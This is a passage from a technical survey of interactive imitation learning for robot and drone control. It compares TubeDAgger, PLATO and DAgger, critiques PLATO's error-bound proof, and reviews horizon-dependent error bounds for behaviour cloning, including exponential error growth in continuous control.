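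Lemmel and colleagues compared TubeDAgger with LazyDAgger, a version of SafeDAgger that switches less often, on simulated walking and balancing tasks. They report two conflicting sets of figures for the number of switches, but TubeDAgger switched less often in both. Its learners earned less reward than LazyDAgger's on a four-legged "ant" (7,740 against 8,013) and a running "half-cheetah" (9,135 against 10,197), but more on a double pendulum (9,360 against 8,651).

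The learner's reward depended on when the expert returned control. In one set of runs on a single pendulum, the expert took over at the edge of the tube. The learner earned the full reward of 1,000 when the expert handed back control at 80% of the tube's radius, but averaged 511 when it did so at 90%. A likely reason is that short interventions record too little of the recovery. *Safe Learning of Locomotion Skills from MPC* avoids very short interventions by giving the expert control for a fixed block of steps whenever a safety policy flags the state as unsafe.

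If the tube is too narrow, the expert flies nearly all the time and the method becomes plain supervised learning. If it is too wide, training stops improving the learner too early. The program also has to match the current state to a moment in the task, which is difficult if the learner is slower than the expert. For aerobatic aircraft, *An Integrated Imitation and Reinforcement Learning Methodology for Robust Agile Aircraft Control* (2024) uses simpler limits, based on errors in the roll, pitch and yaw rates, so that the expert takes over while it can still recover easily.

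A learner that flies successfully under supervision may still fail when it flies alone. In *Aero-VPA*, a planner took over from the learner whenever one of six conditions applied, such as an obstacle within braking distance or five seconds without progress. Over three rounds, the success rate of these flights rose from 73.6% to 94.0%, and the learner's share of the flying rose from about half to 64%. Without supervision, the network trained on the first round completed 21.1% of its missions in a simulated forest, the one trained on two rounds completed 12.8%, and four versions trained on all three completed between 11.1% and 15.6%.

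This was still better than plain supervised learning, which failed on all 60 missions. One of the network's inputs was the last command it had sent, and in the expert's flights that command was almost the same as the next label, so the network learned to repeat its last command. Adding labels from the learner's own flights did not fix this, so reaching new states is not enough if the network can learn an easier rule from its inputs. Each version came from a single training run, so the differences between later rounds are uncertain.

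### Keeping the expert in control

Like PLATO, *Safety-Aware Imitation Learning via MPC-Guided Disturbance Injection* (Qiu, Ciftci and Bansal, 2025) has a competent controller choose every action, but it pushes this expert towards states where a mistake would be serious rather than states the learner is likely to reach. At each step, a planner searches for the input that would best keep the robot away from obstacles. The program then adds to the expert's action a disturbance in the opposite direction to that input, executes the sum, and stores the expert's undisturbed action as the label.

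In simulation, the resulting learner flew a quadrotor safely in 73% of flights, compared with 41% after plain supervised learning. For a four-legged robot, the learner collided in 37% of runs when the disturbance could reach 30% of the control range, and in 19% when it could reach 70%. Qiu and colleagues warn that if the disturbance is too large, the expert can no longer recover and its demonstrations become less useful. Random noise did not reduce collisions on this task. DART's noise, which depends on the learner's errors, reduced them somewhat, but less than the deliberate push towards obstacles.

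Training data can also include states around the expert's path that the aircraft has not flown through. *Efficient Deep Learning of Robust Policies from MPC* (2023) uses a planner that keeps the aircraft within a tube around its planned path despite disturbances, and generates extra training examples from inside that tube. With this method, two demonstrations were enough to train a network for an aerobatic flip, and data collection and training took about 100 seconds.

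Crashes during training also matter less if all the training takes place in a simulator. *Decentralized Real-Time Planning for Multi-UAV Cooperative Manipulation via Imitation Learning* describes a drone controller that was trained only in simulation and then used on real aircraft without modification. In simulation, a crash during DAgger training wastes some computing time but damages no hardware, so PLATO's second planning problem is worth solving only if it produces better data.

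PLATO adapts the teacher to the learner, but recent reinforcement learning with planners often does the reverse, bringing the learned policy closer to the planner's behaviour. Boyalakuntla, Liu and Boularias (2026), in *Beyond Policy Alignment*, describe four methods that do this while the planner chooses the actions during data collection. Their own method also gives more weight to the planner's actions from runs with a high total reward, since the planner's runs vary in quality. *Student-Informed Teacher Training* (2024) adapts the teacher, as PLATO does, but makes the change permanent by training the teacher to behave in ways that its student can copy.

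## Proofs of how error grows with the length of the task

A network that makes only small errors at each step can still fly badly over a long course, so much of the theory of imitation learning concerns how the learner's extra cost, compared with the expert's, grows with the horizon T. The best-known proofs give bounds of order T² for plain supervised learning and order T for DAgger. Kahn and colleagues derive a bound of order T for PLATO, though their proof needs correcting in several places. More recent proofs also give a bound of order T for plain supervised learning, provided the learner can represent the expert exactly.

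In the results below, each step costs between 0 and 1 unless stated otherwise, so a run of T steps costs at most T.

### A slip that is never repaired

Suppose a robot has to walk along a narrow beam. Each step on the beam has a loss of 0. If the robot steps off, it falls, and that step and every remaining step have a loss of 1. The expert never steps off, but the learner steps off with probability ε at each step.

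The learner makes its first slip at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), and the slip costs T − t + 1. The expected cost is the sum over all steps:

εT + ε(1 − ε)(T − 1) + … + ε(1 − ε)^(T−1)

Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, use this sum to explain why error grows quadratically with the length of the task. The table gives the sum for a learner that makes a mistake once in 1,000 steps on average.

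| Steps in the task, T | Expected errors if a slip had no consequences, εT | Expected cost when a slip is never repaired | T²ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 18.8 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 | 1,000 |

While εT is small, the total loss is about T²ε/2, so going from 100 to 200 steps nearly quadruples it. A longer task has both more opportunities for a mistake and more steps to lose after one.

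Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved the general bound

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

where ε is the learner's average error rate in the states that the expert visits. For an expert that always takes the same action in the same state, the proof is short. Until the learner first chooses a different action, it meets the same states as the expert would. The probability of a different action somewhere in the run is at most the sum of T error rates, which is Tε. A run that contains one can cost at most T more than the expert's run, so the expected extra cost is at most T × Tε.

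Rajaraman and colleagues extend this to experts that act partly at random. They replace the error rate with the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

In *An Invitation to Imitation*, Bagnell (2015) recommends reading T as an effective horizon, the length of time one mistake can affect what follows, rather than as the number of decisions. A car that always returns to the middle of its lane within 20 steps of a mistake has a short effective horizon even on a drive of 10,000 steps.

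The beam example shows that the quadratic bound is tight, up to a constant factor, as a bound on any policy with error rate ε. It does not show how a learner will behave after training on real data. Ross and Bagnell gave their own example of a policy with quadratic cost, but Rajaraman and colleagues point out that plain supervised learning solves that example perfectly from a single expert run, so training would not produce the bad policy.

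### Recoverability and DAgger's guarantee

On the beam, even the expert could not recover from a slip, but many mistakes are less serious. Ross and colleagues trained learners to play the video game *Super Mario Bros.* by imitating a planner that jumps over obstacles from some distance away. The supervised learner often got stuck pressed against an obstacle because its data contained no such states, although the planner could have jumped clear from there.

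Recoverability, μ, measures how much a mistake costs when the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Let Q*(s, a) be the expected cost of taking action a in state s and letting the expert act from then on. Then μ is the largest value of

Q*(s, a) − Q*(s, expert's action)

over all actions and all states that the learner can reach. Ross and colleagues prove that

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + μTε

where ε is now the error rate in the states that the learner itself visits. The proof starts with the expert in control of the whole run and hands over one more step to the learner at a time. Each handover adds cost only if the learner and the expert disagree at that step, which happens with probability ε on average, and then adds at most μ. There are T handovers.

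If the beam is only a line painted on the floor, the expert can step back onto it at once, and μ is 1. A supervised learner has no labels from beside the line, so after a slip it may wander for the rest of the run, and its expected total loss over 1,000 steps can still be 368. For a learner with an error rate of 0.001 in all the states it visits, including those beside the line, the expected total loss is at most 1.

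It is hard to achieve a low error rate in the states the learner reaches, because those states change whenever the learner changes. Ross and Bagnell's forward training algorithm avoids this problem by training a separate policy for each time step, in order, so a task with 10,000 steps would need 10,000 policies. The policy for step 50 trains on the states that the first 49 policies lead to, which are the states it will later act in.

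DAgger trains a single policy, and its guarantee comes from online learning, the study of predictors that face a new test in every round. In round i, the current policy π_i incurs a loss ℓ_i(π_i), its error in the states visited in that round, before it trains on them. A training method has no regret if

(1/N) Σ ℓ_i(π_i) − min_π (1/N) Σ ℓ_i(π)

tends to zero, or falls below it, as the number of rounds N grows. The first term is the average loss of the policies as they were when each round began. The second is the average loss of the best single policy, chosen with hindsight.

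DAgger retrains on all the data so far, so it always picks the policy that would have done best in the earlier rounds. This has no regret if the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere at least as much as some fixed parabola. Suppose one policy could fit all the states from all the rounds with an average error of ε_N. The policies that DAgger used then had an average error of little more than ε_N, and at least one of them did no worse than the average. Once the expert has stopped helping, that policy chose the states on which its error was measured, so its error rate is low in its own states. Ross and colleagues conclude that after about μT rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors, at least one policy satisfies

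J(π) ≤ J(π*) + μTε_N + O(1)

where O(1) is an amount that does not grow with T.

This version assumes unlimited data in each round. With a few runs per round, the proof needs on the order of μ²T² rounds. The loss of a neural network is not convex in its weights, and Bagnell notes that formal results exist only for simpler learners such as linear predictors, although DAgger often works well with more complex ones. The expert's share of control, β, also has to become very small, because the states visited under the mixture can differ from the learner's own by up to 2Tβ. This bound is informative only when β is below 1/T, or 0.1% for a task of 1,000 steps. The theorem also does not ensure that ε_N is small, so its guarantee is weak if the learner's mistakes lead to states that no available policy can handle.

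The improvement over supervised learning disappears if μ is of order T, because μTε is then of order T²ε again. Since μ is a maximum, one kind of fatal mistake is enough to make it this large. If a collision adds 1 to the total cost for every remaining step, a mistake that a quadrotor makes just in front of a tree early in the flight brings μ close to T, even if the expert could easily correct every mistake in open air.

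### PLATO's theorem line by line

DAgger's guarantee requires the learner to act during training. Kahn and colleagues set out to prove a similar guarantee for a teacher that only leans towards the learner. Their theorem states that

J(π_θ) ≤ J(π*) + δ√ε_θ* O(T) + O(1)

where O(T) grows no faster than in proportion to T. The proof uses three quantities:

- δ plays the part of μ. It limits the extra cost of letting the learner act for one step before the optimal controller takes over.
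- ε_θ* limits the KL divergence between the learner and the optimal controller in the training states, so it measures how well the learner has fitted its labels.
- ε_λθ limits the KL divergence between the adaptive teacher and the learner in every state. Raising the penalty weight λ makes it smaller.

Let d_θ and d_λ be the states that the learner and the teacher visit at time t, and let l(x) be the probability that the learner and the optimal controller choose different actions in state x. Each sum runs over the T time steps.

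1. J(π_θ) − J(π*) = Σ E[ Q_t(x, π_θ) − Q_t(x, π*) ], with x from d_θ
2. ≤ δ Σ E[ l(x) ], with x from d_θ
3. ≤ δ Σ ( E[ l(x) ] + 2 l_max t√ε_λθ ), with x from d_λ
4. ≤ δ Σ ( √ε_θ* + 2t√ε_θ*√ε_λθ )
5. = δT√ε_θ* + δT(T + 1)√ε_θ*√ε_λθ

Line 1 uses the same step-by-step handover as DAgger's proof, and line 2 counts at most δ for each disagreement. Line 3 replaces the learner's states with the teacher's, where the labels are, and adds a term because the two sets of states drift apart over time. If the two policies are within ε_λθ of each other at every step, their state distributions at time t differ by at most 2t√ε_λθ. Here l_max is the largest value of l(x). Line 4 substitutes the training error, and line 5 adds up the terms. If ε_λθ is of order 1/T², the second term in line 5 also grows only linearly in T, which gives the theorem.

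### Where the proof needs repair

Line 2 fails for continuous actions. Kahn and colleagues define l(x) by drawing one action from the learner and another, independently, from the optimal controller. Two independent draws of a motor speed from a Gaussian are almost never equal, so l(x) is 1 even if the two policies are identical. They then claim that l(x) is no larger than the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical policies.

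The natural repair is to leave out l(x) and use the total variation distance directly. If the costs of all actions available in a state lie within a range of δ, the expected costs of two policies differ by at most δ times the total variation distance between them. For two Gaussians whose means are a tenth of a standard deviation apart, that distance is about 0.04. This repair requires a slightly stronger condition on δ, which must cover every action and not just the learner's average. The rest of line 2 then holds, because the total variation distance is at most the square root of the KL divergence.

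The step from line 3 to line 4 has a more damaging flaw. It replaces l_max, a maximum over all states, with √ε_θ*, which Kahn and colleagues assume only for the training states. The price in line 3 exists precisely because the learner may visit states that the teacher does not, and the learner could be completely wrong there. With a maximum of 1, the bound becomes

J(π_θ) ≤ J(π*) + δT√ε_θ* + δT(T + 1)√ε_λθ

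The last term no longer shrinks as the learner fits its labels better. If ε_λθ is 1/T² and δ is 1, the term equals T + 1, which exceeds the maximum total cost of a run, so the bound is vacuous. The term stays constant as T grows only if ε_λθ is of order 1/T⁴.

A tighter calculation slightly relaxes the requirement on ε_λθ. KL divergence adds up over time steps, so after t steps the divergence between the teacher's and learner's runs is at most tε_λθ, and their total variation distance is at most √(tε_λθ/2). Because this bound grows with √t rather than t, ε_λθ only needs to be of order 1/T³.

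The remaining gap in the proof is that it uses a single θ for two successive networks. The network that PLATO retrains after each round has a low error on the new data, but the teacher collected those data while following the previous network. The proof therefore requires a network that already has a low error on data collected by a teacher matched to that same network, and the algorithm doesn't guarantee this.

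The gap closes if retraining hardly changes the network, as may happen late in training. DAgger's no-regret argument would also close it, because it uses each policy's loss on data collected after that policy was trained. PLATO also retrains on all earlier data, so the argument could apply there too, but the proof would then have to assume a strongly convex loss.

### Matching the learner and avoiding crashes

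Even a repaired theorem requires the teacher to behave almost exactly like the learner, which includes crashing about as often. If the two policies are within ε_λθ of each other at every step, the probability of any event during a run, such as a crash, differs between them by at most √(Tε_λθ/2). The table applies this bound to a flight of 100 steps. Its last column assumes Gaussian policies with equal spread and gives the largest difference allowed between their average commands to a single motor.

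| ε_λθ | Largest difference in crash rates | Largest difference in the average command, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 1/T² | 7 percentage points | 0.014 |
| 1/T³ | 0.7 percentage points | 0.0014 |
| 1/T⁴ | 0.07 percentage points | 0.00014 |

If a half-trained network would crash in 50% of its flights, a teacher that meets even the loosest of these conditions must crash in at least 43%. The theorem requires the teacher to agree closely with the learner in every state, but the adaptive teacher is safe because it overrides the learner near obstacles.

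The simulated flights almost certainly did not meet the theorem's condition. PLATO's teacher rarely crashed, even right after a change of course, when the networks could not have flown safely. Kahn and colleagues also did not choose λ by calculating ε_λθ. The theorem therefore does not explain why PLATO's networks flew well.

The conflict arises mainly early in training. Once the learner flies about as safely as the planner, a teacher can follow it closely without crashing, so an engineer could raise λ from round to round. DAgger can similarly leave the expert in control at first, but its guarantee also depends on the learner eventually taking over.

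### Linear growth without interaction

The contrast between T² and T was long the main theoretical argument for letting the learner influence the training states. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that this contrast depends on how one analyses supervised learning. The paper assumes a deterministic expert, which always takes the same action in the same state. It also assumes that the problem is realizable, meaning that the learner's set of possible policies includes the expert's, and that the learner shares parameters across time, as when one network chooses the action at every step.

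The learner minimizes the logarithmic loss, which is −log p for each recorded action, where p is the probability the learner gave that action. The loss is about 0.1 when p is 0.9 and about 4.6 when p is 0.01. Many networks that choose between separate options already train with this loss.

Let p now be the probability that the learner and the expert disagree at least once in a run, rather than at a single step. This probability is the same whether the learner or the expert is acting, because both produce the same run up to their first disagreement. An error rate measured on the expert's runs therefore also applies to the learner's runs, and the learner's extra cost is at most pT.

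The remaining step is to show that p is small. Suppose the learner has 1,000 expert runs and chooses from a million candidate policies, one of which is the expert's. A candidate that disagrees with the expert in more than 2.1% of runs has less than one chance in a billion of matching all 1,000. There are at most a million such candidates, so the probability that any of them matches all 1,000 is below 0.1%. A learner that fits the data perfectly therefore almost certainly disagrees with the expert in at most 2.1% of runs, which limits its extra cost to at most 0.021T. The 2.1% limit does not depend on the length of the runs.

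In general, with K candidate policies and n expert runs, the extra cost is of order T ln K / n. The older bound of T²ε still holds, but ε shrinks as the task grows because longer runs contain more labels that can rule out a wrong policy. This cancels one factor of T. On the beam, p is about Tε, so T²ε is about Tp.

The argument that counts a million candidates applies to any learner that fits its data perfectly. The logarithmic loss matters when the fit is imperfect. Foster and colleagues show that if training minimizes the number of wrong actions but stops slightly short of the minimum, the leftover error can again be multiplied by an extra factor of T. Training with the logarithmic loss avoids this extra factor.

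### Limits that apply to every method

Foster and colleagues also prove that interaction cannot improve on this result in general. For any n and T, they construct a task with two states, two actions and two candidate policies on which every method has an expected extra cost of at least a constant times T/n. The bound holds for methods that query the expert in the learner's own states, even if μ is 1 and the learner knows how the states change.

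Earlier limits were proved for policies that can use a separate rule at every time step. The number of candidate policies, K, then grows exponentially with T, so ln K is proportional to T and the error of supervised learning is again of order T². For a task with S states, Rajaraman and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee an error better than order ST²/n, even with queries, because the learner has no information about the right action at a state it has never visited, and a wrong action there may make it fail for the rest of the task.

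*On the Value of Interaction and Function Approximation in Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, 2021) adds the assumption of recoverability. Querying the expert then reduces the learner's performance gap to the expert to order μST/n, while without queries the gap remains of order ST²/n in the worst case. The paper also shows that, without queries, the gap grows linearly in T for linear policies that share parameters across time, a special case of what Foster and colleagues later proved for general policies.

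The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.

| Assumptions (deterministic expert) | Expert runs only | With queries in the learner's states |
|---|---|---|
| Separate rule for each step, mistakes may be fatal | ST²/n | ST²/n |
| Separate rule for each step, recoverability μ | ST²/n | μST/n |
| One shared rule, expert among the K candidates | T ln K / n | No better than T/n in the worst case |

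Most practical work uses one network for the whole task, so the last row is usually the relevant one. In every entry, n is the number of whole runs, and each run contains T labels. With a fixed total of M labels, n is therefore M/T, and the last row becomes T² ln K / M without queries and at least T²/M with them. A longer task thus needs more labels to reach the same error, even with queries.

Rajaraman and colleagues show that knowing exactly how actions change the state can reduce error where querying the expert cannot. With this knowledge, the factor of T² for separate rules falls to T^1.5 without any queries. Their method copies the expert in every state that appears in one half of the data. In other states, it chooses actions so that the resulting runs resemble those in the other half. A planner such as PLATO's already needs a model of the machine, though usually only an approximate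 one.

If the expert acts at random, the number of runs needed to keep the extra cost below a fixed amount may have to grow as T² instead of T, even with a shared rule. Foster and colleagues prove that queries cannot avoid this in general. The growth returns to order T if no single action, better or worse than the expert's, changes the expected total cost by more than a constant.

### Experiments with longer tasks

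Foster and colleagues tested the prediction by training networks on expert runs of 50 to 500 steps in Walker2d, where a simulated two-legged figure walks to the right by controlling its joints, and Beamrider, an Atari game where the player shoots enemies. They scaled the rewards so that the expert's average total did not grow with the length of the run, T. If a network's shortfall from the expert is of order T before scaling, it then appears as a flat line, and if it is of order T², it appears as a rising line.

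In Walker2d, the learner's shortfall depended little on the horizon. In Beamrider, it fell slightly as runs got longer, possibly because longer runs contain more labels.

In two other tasks, the shortfall rose with the horizon, slightly in a simple driving game and more clearly when a small language model had to close a sequence of brackets in the right order. Foster and colleagues attribute the rise to the expert's policy becoming more complex as the sequences get longer, which gives the learner more candidates to consider. The size of the expert network's weights, a rough measure of complexity, grew considerably in the bracket task and only a little in the driving game.

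These experiments favoured supervised learning by design. The learner had the same network architecture as the expert, so it could represent the expert exactly, and the expert acted deterministically. None of the experiments included an interactive method, so they test the predicted growth with T but not the claim that interaction adds nothing.

The theory also fits Walker2d less well than Beamrider, because any difference between two actions counts as a disagreement in the proof, and a learned joint command almost never equals the expert's exactly. For continuous actions, *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* proves that error can grow exponentially with the horizon even in stable systems.

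### What interaction can still add

The lower bound of T/n applies to the worst-case task, and interaction can help a great deal in others. Foster and colleagues construct tasks where it helps that much for reasons unrelated to the horizon, though they call the examples somewhat contrived.

Querying the expert can help when its actions are hard to reproduce but mistakes are easy to correct. In a two-step task, suppose the expert's first action follows a complicated random rule, while its second action is simple and can correct any mistake in the first. A learner that only sees the expert's runs has to reproduce the complicated rule, which takes a number of runs proportional to the rule's complexity. A learner that can query the expert after its own first action needs only a few runs, because it can make the mistake and learn the correction.

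Exploration can also help the learner. Foster and colleagues add a state to their worst-case task. The expert's action in that state reveals which of two candidate policies it is following, but the expert never goes there, so its runs don't include that action. DAgger doesn't go there either and does no better than supervised learning. A method that deliberately visits the state identifies the expert's policy after a few runs.

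The one-variable machine that starts at zero has the same structure, since only a deliberate disturbance moves it to an informative state. This is a theoretical argument for sub-optimal execution that does not depend on matching the learner's states.

### Learners that cannot represent the expert

Realizability is the assumption most likely to fail in practice. PLATO's small networks, for example, had less information than the planner they copied, so they probably could not reproduce its actions exactly. If so, the linear bound for supervised learning does not apply to them.

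*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) compares policies by the squared Hellinger distance between the distributions of runs they produce, which is zero when the distributions are identical. In one example, the best policy available to the learner is at a distance of ε² from the expert, but supervised learning with the logarithmic loss picks one at a distance of order ε²T, where T is the number of steps in the task. If the best available distance is 0.0001, the learner's could be about 0.1 on a task of 1,000 steps. In other examples, the learner picks a useless policy even though a good one is available.

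Interaction does not automatically solve this problem. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that any method that adds up a separate loss for each time step, including methods that use the objectives of interactive imitation, can lose a factor of order T in this way. A method that compares whole runs can keep the factor constant, but it is impractical to compute. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, they prove that no efficient algorithm can keep the factor constant for one simple family of models. The result also depends on how one measures the mismatch. Foster and colleagues use a stricter measure, which can be infinite if the learner gives almost no probability to something the expert does. When the mismatch is small by that measure, the horizon adds no extra factor.

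Other work looks for forms of interaction that suit a limited learner. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) includes experiments on which states a learner should restart from when practising continuous control tasks. In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026), Viano, Moulin and colleagues have the learner represent the expert's value function instead of the expert's policy. This function gives the expected total reward of taking each action and then letting the expert continue.

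The value function can be much simpler than the policy. An expert pilot might follow a complicated habit of passing some trees on the left and others on the right, even though both sides are equally good. A small network may be unable to reproduce this habit, but to fly as well as the expert it only needs to assign both sides the same value.

Viano and colleagues' algorithm, OVI, trains the policy one time step at a time, as forward training does. It runs the policy for the steps already learned and collects the expert's action in the states it reaches. It then searches its candidate value functions for the one on which the policy does worst compared with the expert, changes the policy to do better on that function, and repeats. The true value function is one of the candidates, so if the policy does nearly as well as the expert on every candidate, it also does so on the true value function.

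Viano and colleagues prove that the number of queries depends on the number of candidate value functions and not on the complexity of the expert's policy. They also prove that without queries or stronger assumptions, any method needs an amount of data that grows with the number of states or the complexity of the policy. The guarantee is far from practical because the number of queries includes a factor of T⁵, which is ten billion for a task of T = 100 steps.

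The experiments were more encouraging. OVI outperformed supervised learning, DAgger and an offline method that also learns values, when the offline methods had 10 expert runs and the interactive ones had 10 rounds of queries. The expert's network had layers 64 units wide, and the learners' layers were narrower. OVI's advantage was largest when the learner's network was much smaller than the expert's.

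OVI has to infer values from the expert's choices because it is not given the rewards. A planner such as PLATO's has an explicit cost function and could estimate the values directly. Foster and colleagues show that providing these values can reduce the data requirement by an arbitrarily large factor compared with action labels alone, but only if they cover the states that the learner visits, not just those in the expert's own runs.

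## Proofs for continuous control: stability and coverage

The bounds of order T for supervised learning are not very informative for continuous actions, because they count any difference between two actions as a disagreement. It is more useful to ask how far a small difference in action pushes the machine off course and whether the machine comes back, both of which depend on stability.

### Open-loop and closed-loop stability

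A machine is open-loop stable if the effect of a disturbance fades while the actions follow a fixed schedule that ignores the state. It is closed-loop stable under a particular controller if the effect fades while that controller reacts to the state. A hanging pendulum with some friction is open-loop stable. A pendulum balanced upright is not, but a good controller makes it closed-loop stable.

For a linear machine x' = Ax + Bu with controller u = Kx, open-loop stability means that every eigenvalue of A has magnitude below 1. Closed-loop stability means the same for A + BK. The one-variable machine with a growth factor of 1.2 is open-loop unstable, and any gain between 0.2 and 2.2 makes it closed-loop stable.

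Some robots are open-loop stable because of a second controller that the learner does not observe. Zhang and colleagues' 2025 analysis of action chunking and noise injection gives the example of a policy that outputs target positions for a robot's hand. A fast low-level controller moves the hand to each target and corrects disturbances on the way, so the policy is in effect controlling a stable system.

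The proofs use a strong form of stability called exponential incremental input-to-state stability. It compares two runs of the same machine, which start at x_1 and x̃_1 and receive the actions u_k and ũ_k. The machine is stable in this sense if there are constants C ≥ 1 and ρ between 0 and 1 such that

‖x_{t+1} − x̃_{t+1}‖ ≤ Cρ^t ‖x_1 − x̃_1‖ + Σ_{k=1}^{t} Cρ^{t−k} ‖u_k − ũ_k‖

for every pair of runs, where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. Both the difference in starting states and each difference in actions lose influence exponentially. With C = 1 and ρ = 0.8, two runs that start a distance of 1 apart and receive the same actions are at most 0.11 apart after 10 steps. If they start together and their actions differ by 0.01 at every step, they never move more than 0.05 apart. In the closed-loop version, u_k and ũ_k are disturbances added to the controller's own actions.

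Even if the machine is stable under the expert, training limits the learner's errors only on the expert's path, and off it they can compound. If those errors were disturbances of at most 0.01 everywhere, the learner should stay within 0.05 of the expert's path, and imitation should be easy.

The argument works if the machine is stable under the learner's own policy. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie show that the learner's extra cost is then at most C(2 + L)/(1 − ρ) times its error on the expert's runs, provided the cost changes gradually with the state and action. L limits how quickly the learner's action changes with the state, and the factor does not contain T. However, a low error on the expert's runs does not ensure that the machine is stable under the learner's policy.

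### Two machines with identical demonstrations

Simchowitz and colleagues prove this with a pair of linear systems. Each has two state variables, p and q, and two actions, u, which acts on p, and v, which acts on q. The table gives the pair for one value of a parameter in their construction.

| | Machine 1 | Machine 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Next p | 1.4p + 0.6q + u | −0.9p + 0.6q + u |
| Next q | −0.6p + 0.2q + v | 0.2q + v |
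| Expert's u | −1.4p − 0.6q | 0.9p − 0.6q |
| Expert's v | 0.6p | 0 |

Both machines are open-loop stable, and closed-loop stable under their own experts, which bring p to zero in one step and shrink q to a fifth of its value.

If every demonstration starts with p = 0, then p stays at zero, and the expert applies u = −0.6q and v = 0 on either machine. The two sets of demonstrations are identical, so the learner cannot tell which machine it has. It can learn the response to q perfectly, but the data do not determine its response to p, so its rule for the first action is u = ap − 0.6q, where a is an arbitrary number.

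When this learner acts alone, the next p is (1.4 + a)p on machine 1 and (−0.9 + a)p on machine 2. Machine 1 is stable only if a lies between −2.4 and −0.4, and machine 2 only if a lies between −0.1 and 1.9. These ranges do not overlap, so every choice of a leaves at least one machine unstable. Even with the best compromise, a = −0.25, the magnitude of p grows by 15% per step on both machines. An error of 0.001 grows to about 1 in 50 steps.

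Both machines are open-loop stable, so a learner that applied no control would be safe. Copying the expert removes this protection. On machine 1, a positive p pushes q below zero, and the negative q then pulls p back. The expert's term −0.6q cancels that pull, which is harmless as long as the expert also applies −1.4p. The learner copies −0.6q but has no data from which to learn −1.4p.

A single disturbance would distinguish the two experts, because at p = 0.1 and q = 0 the first applies u = −0.14 and the second applies u = 0.09.

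### Exponential error from expert runs alone

The linear pair alone does not complete the proof, because a learner that fits its data perfectly would keep p at exactly zero. Simchowitz and colleagues therefore add a second region of the state space, where half of the runs start. In that region the expert's first action follows a complicated curve and takes the machine exactly to the origin. The learner can only approximate the curve from n runs, so it lands slightly off the origin, with a small non-zero p that the instability then amplifies.

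Their first theorem covers learners with simple policies. A policy is simple if it depends only on the current state, its average action varies smoothly with that state, and any randomness in its actions is the same in every state. Most ordinary networks trained to output one action fit this description. Some learning method achieves an error of order ε_n on the expert's runs, where ε_n falls as a power of n. But for every method that returns a simple policy, there is a task in the family on which the error in execution is at least of order

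1.05^T ε_n

up to a ceiling that depends on how sharply the learner's action may vary. The factor 1.05^T is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200. If ε_n falls as 1/√n, the number of expert runs has to double for every seven steps added to the task just to keep this bound constant.

The theorem applies to any use of the expert's runs, including offline reinforcement learning with a known cost function. It does not apply if the learner can try out actions on the machine or ask the expert for more labels.

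More elaborate policies can avoid failure in this construction. Suppose a machine follows x' = ±2x + u and the learner does not know the sign. A policy that alternates between u = 2x and u = −2x brings the state to zero within two steps, whichever sign is correct. Simchowitz and colleagues also trained networks on their hard task. As an ordinary network trained, its error on held-out expert data fell while its error in execution rose. Diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually removing noise from a random starting point, did better. Over long runs, purely random actions outperformed all the trained policies, because the machine is open-loop stable and random actions do not react to the state.

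Another theorem shows that if the machine may be open-loop unstable, no kind of policy prevents error from growing exponentially with the length of the task, even when the machine is closed-loop stable under the expert. It gives a lower bound of order 2^T ε_n, up to a constant ceiling, for every method that learns from expert runs alone, including methods whose policies are random, irregular or use the whole history. At this rate, an error of one in a million reaches the ceiling in about 20 steps. The proof requires a state with many variables, at least 43 for a task of 100 steps, because policies like the alternating one still work in one dimension.

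These bounds assume that the learner does not know how its machine responds to actions. A learner that does know can in principle consider only policies that stabilize the machine, which removes the exponential growth, although the search may be slow. A planner already contains a model of the machine, but in the usual practice the planner uses this model to compute labels and the network is then trained without it. The lower bounds describe the risk in that practice, and do not prove that supervised learning from a planner must fail.

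### Consistency with the horizon-independent bounds

Foster and colleagues' bound of order T requires a small probability that the learner and the expert ever disagree, so it does not contradict an exponential lower bound. More data can make this probability small when there are only a few possible actions.

Simchowitz and colleagues show with an example why this fails for continuous actions. A learner sees n exact samples of an unknown curve whose slope stays between -1 and 1. It can learn the curve to within about 1/n, so 1,000 samples give an average error of about 0.001. Yet the probability that its answer is exactly right at a new point can still be zero. The probability of disagreement is then 1, and a bound of T times this probability does not rule out failure at every step. The Hellinger distance, which Foster and colleagues use in the general case, has the same problem for deterministic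 experts, because it reaches its maximum whenever two deterministic actions differ at all.

Rounding actions to a grid makes exact agreement possible again, but the machine receives the rounded actions, and the rounding error can grow exponentially. Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, give conditions under which this error grows only polynomially with T. The dynamics must be stable around the expert's runs, and nearby states must lead to nearly the same probabilities for each rounded action. A deterministic expert easily breaks the strict form of the second condition, since a tiny change in the state can move its action from one grid value to the next. Cao and Xie therefore also use a looser form that ignores small differences between actions. Evenly spaced grid values satisfy this looser form more readily than values a network has learned from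 data.

Adding Gaussian noise to the expert's actions also makes the distances finite. Zhang and colleagues point out that the resulting guarantee applies to a learner and an expert that both keep acting noisily after training, whereas engineers usually want the noise only during data collection.

### Expert runs that already cover enough

Plain supervised learning can succeed in continuous control if the expert's runs spread out enough by themselves. Simchowitz and colleagues call a distribution of states well-spread if it has a probability density whose logarithm changes gradually across some region, and if states rarely fall outside that region or close to its edge. If the expert's states are well-spread at every step after the first, and the policies are smooth and deterministic, the learner's extra cost is at most of order

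T · (C/(1 − ρ))² · (training error + √ε)

where ε is the small probability of a state outside the region or near its edge. The training error must also be below a fixed threshold. The machine has to be stable under the expert, but it may be open-loop unstable.

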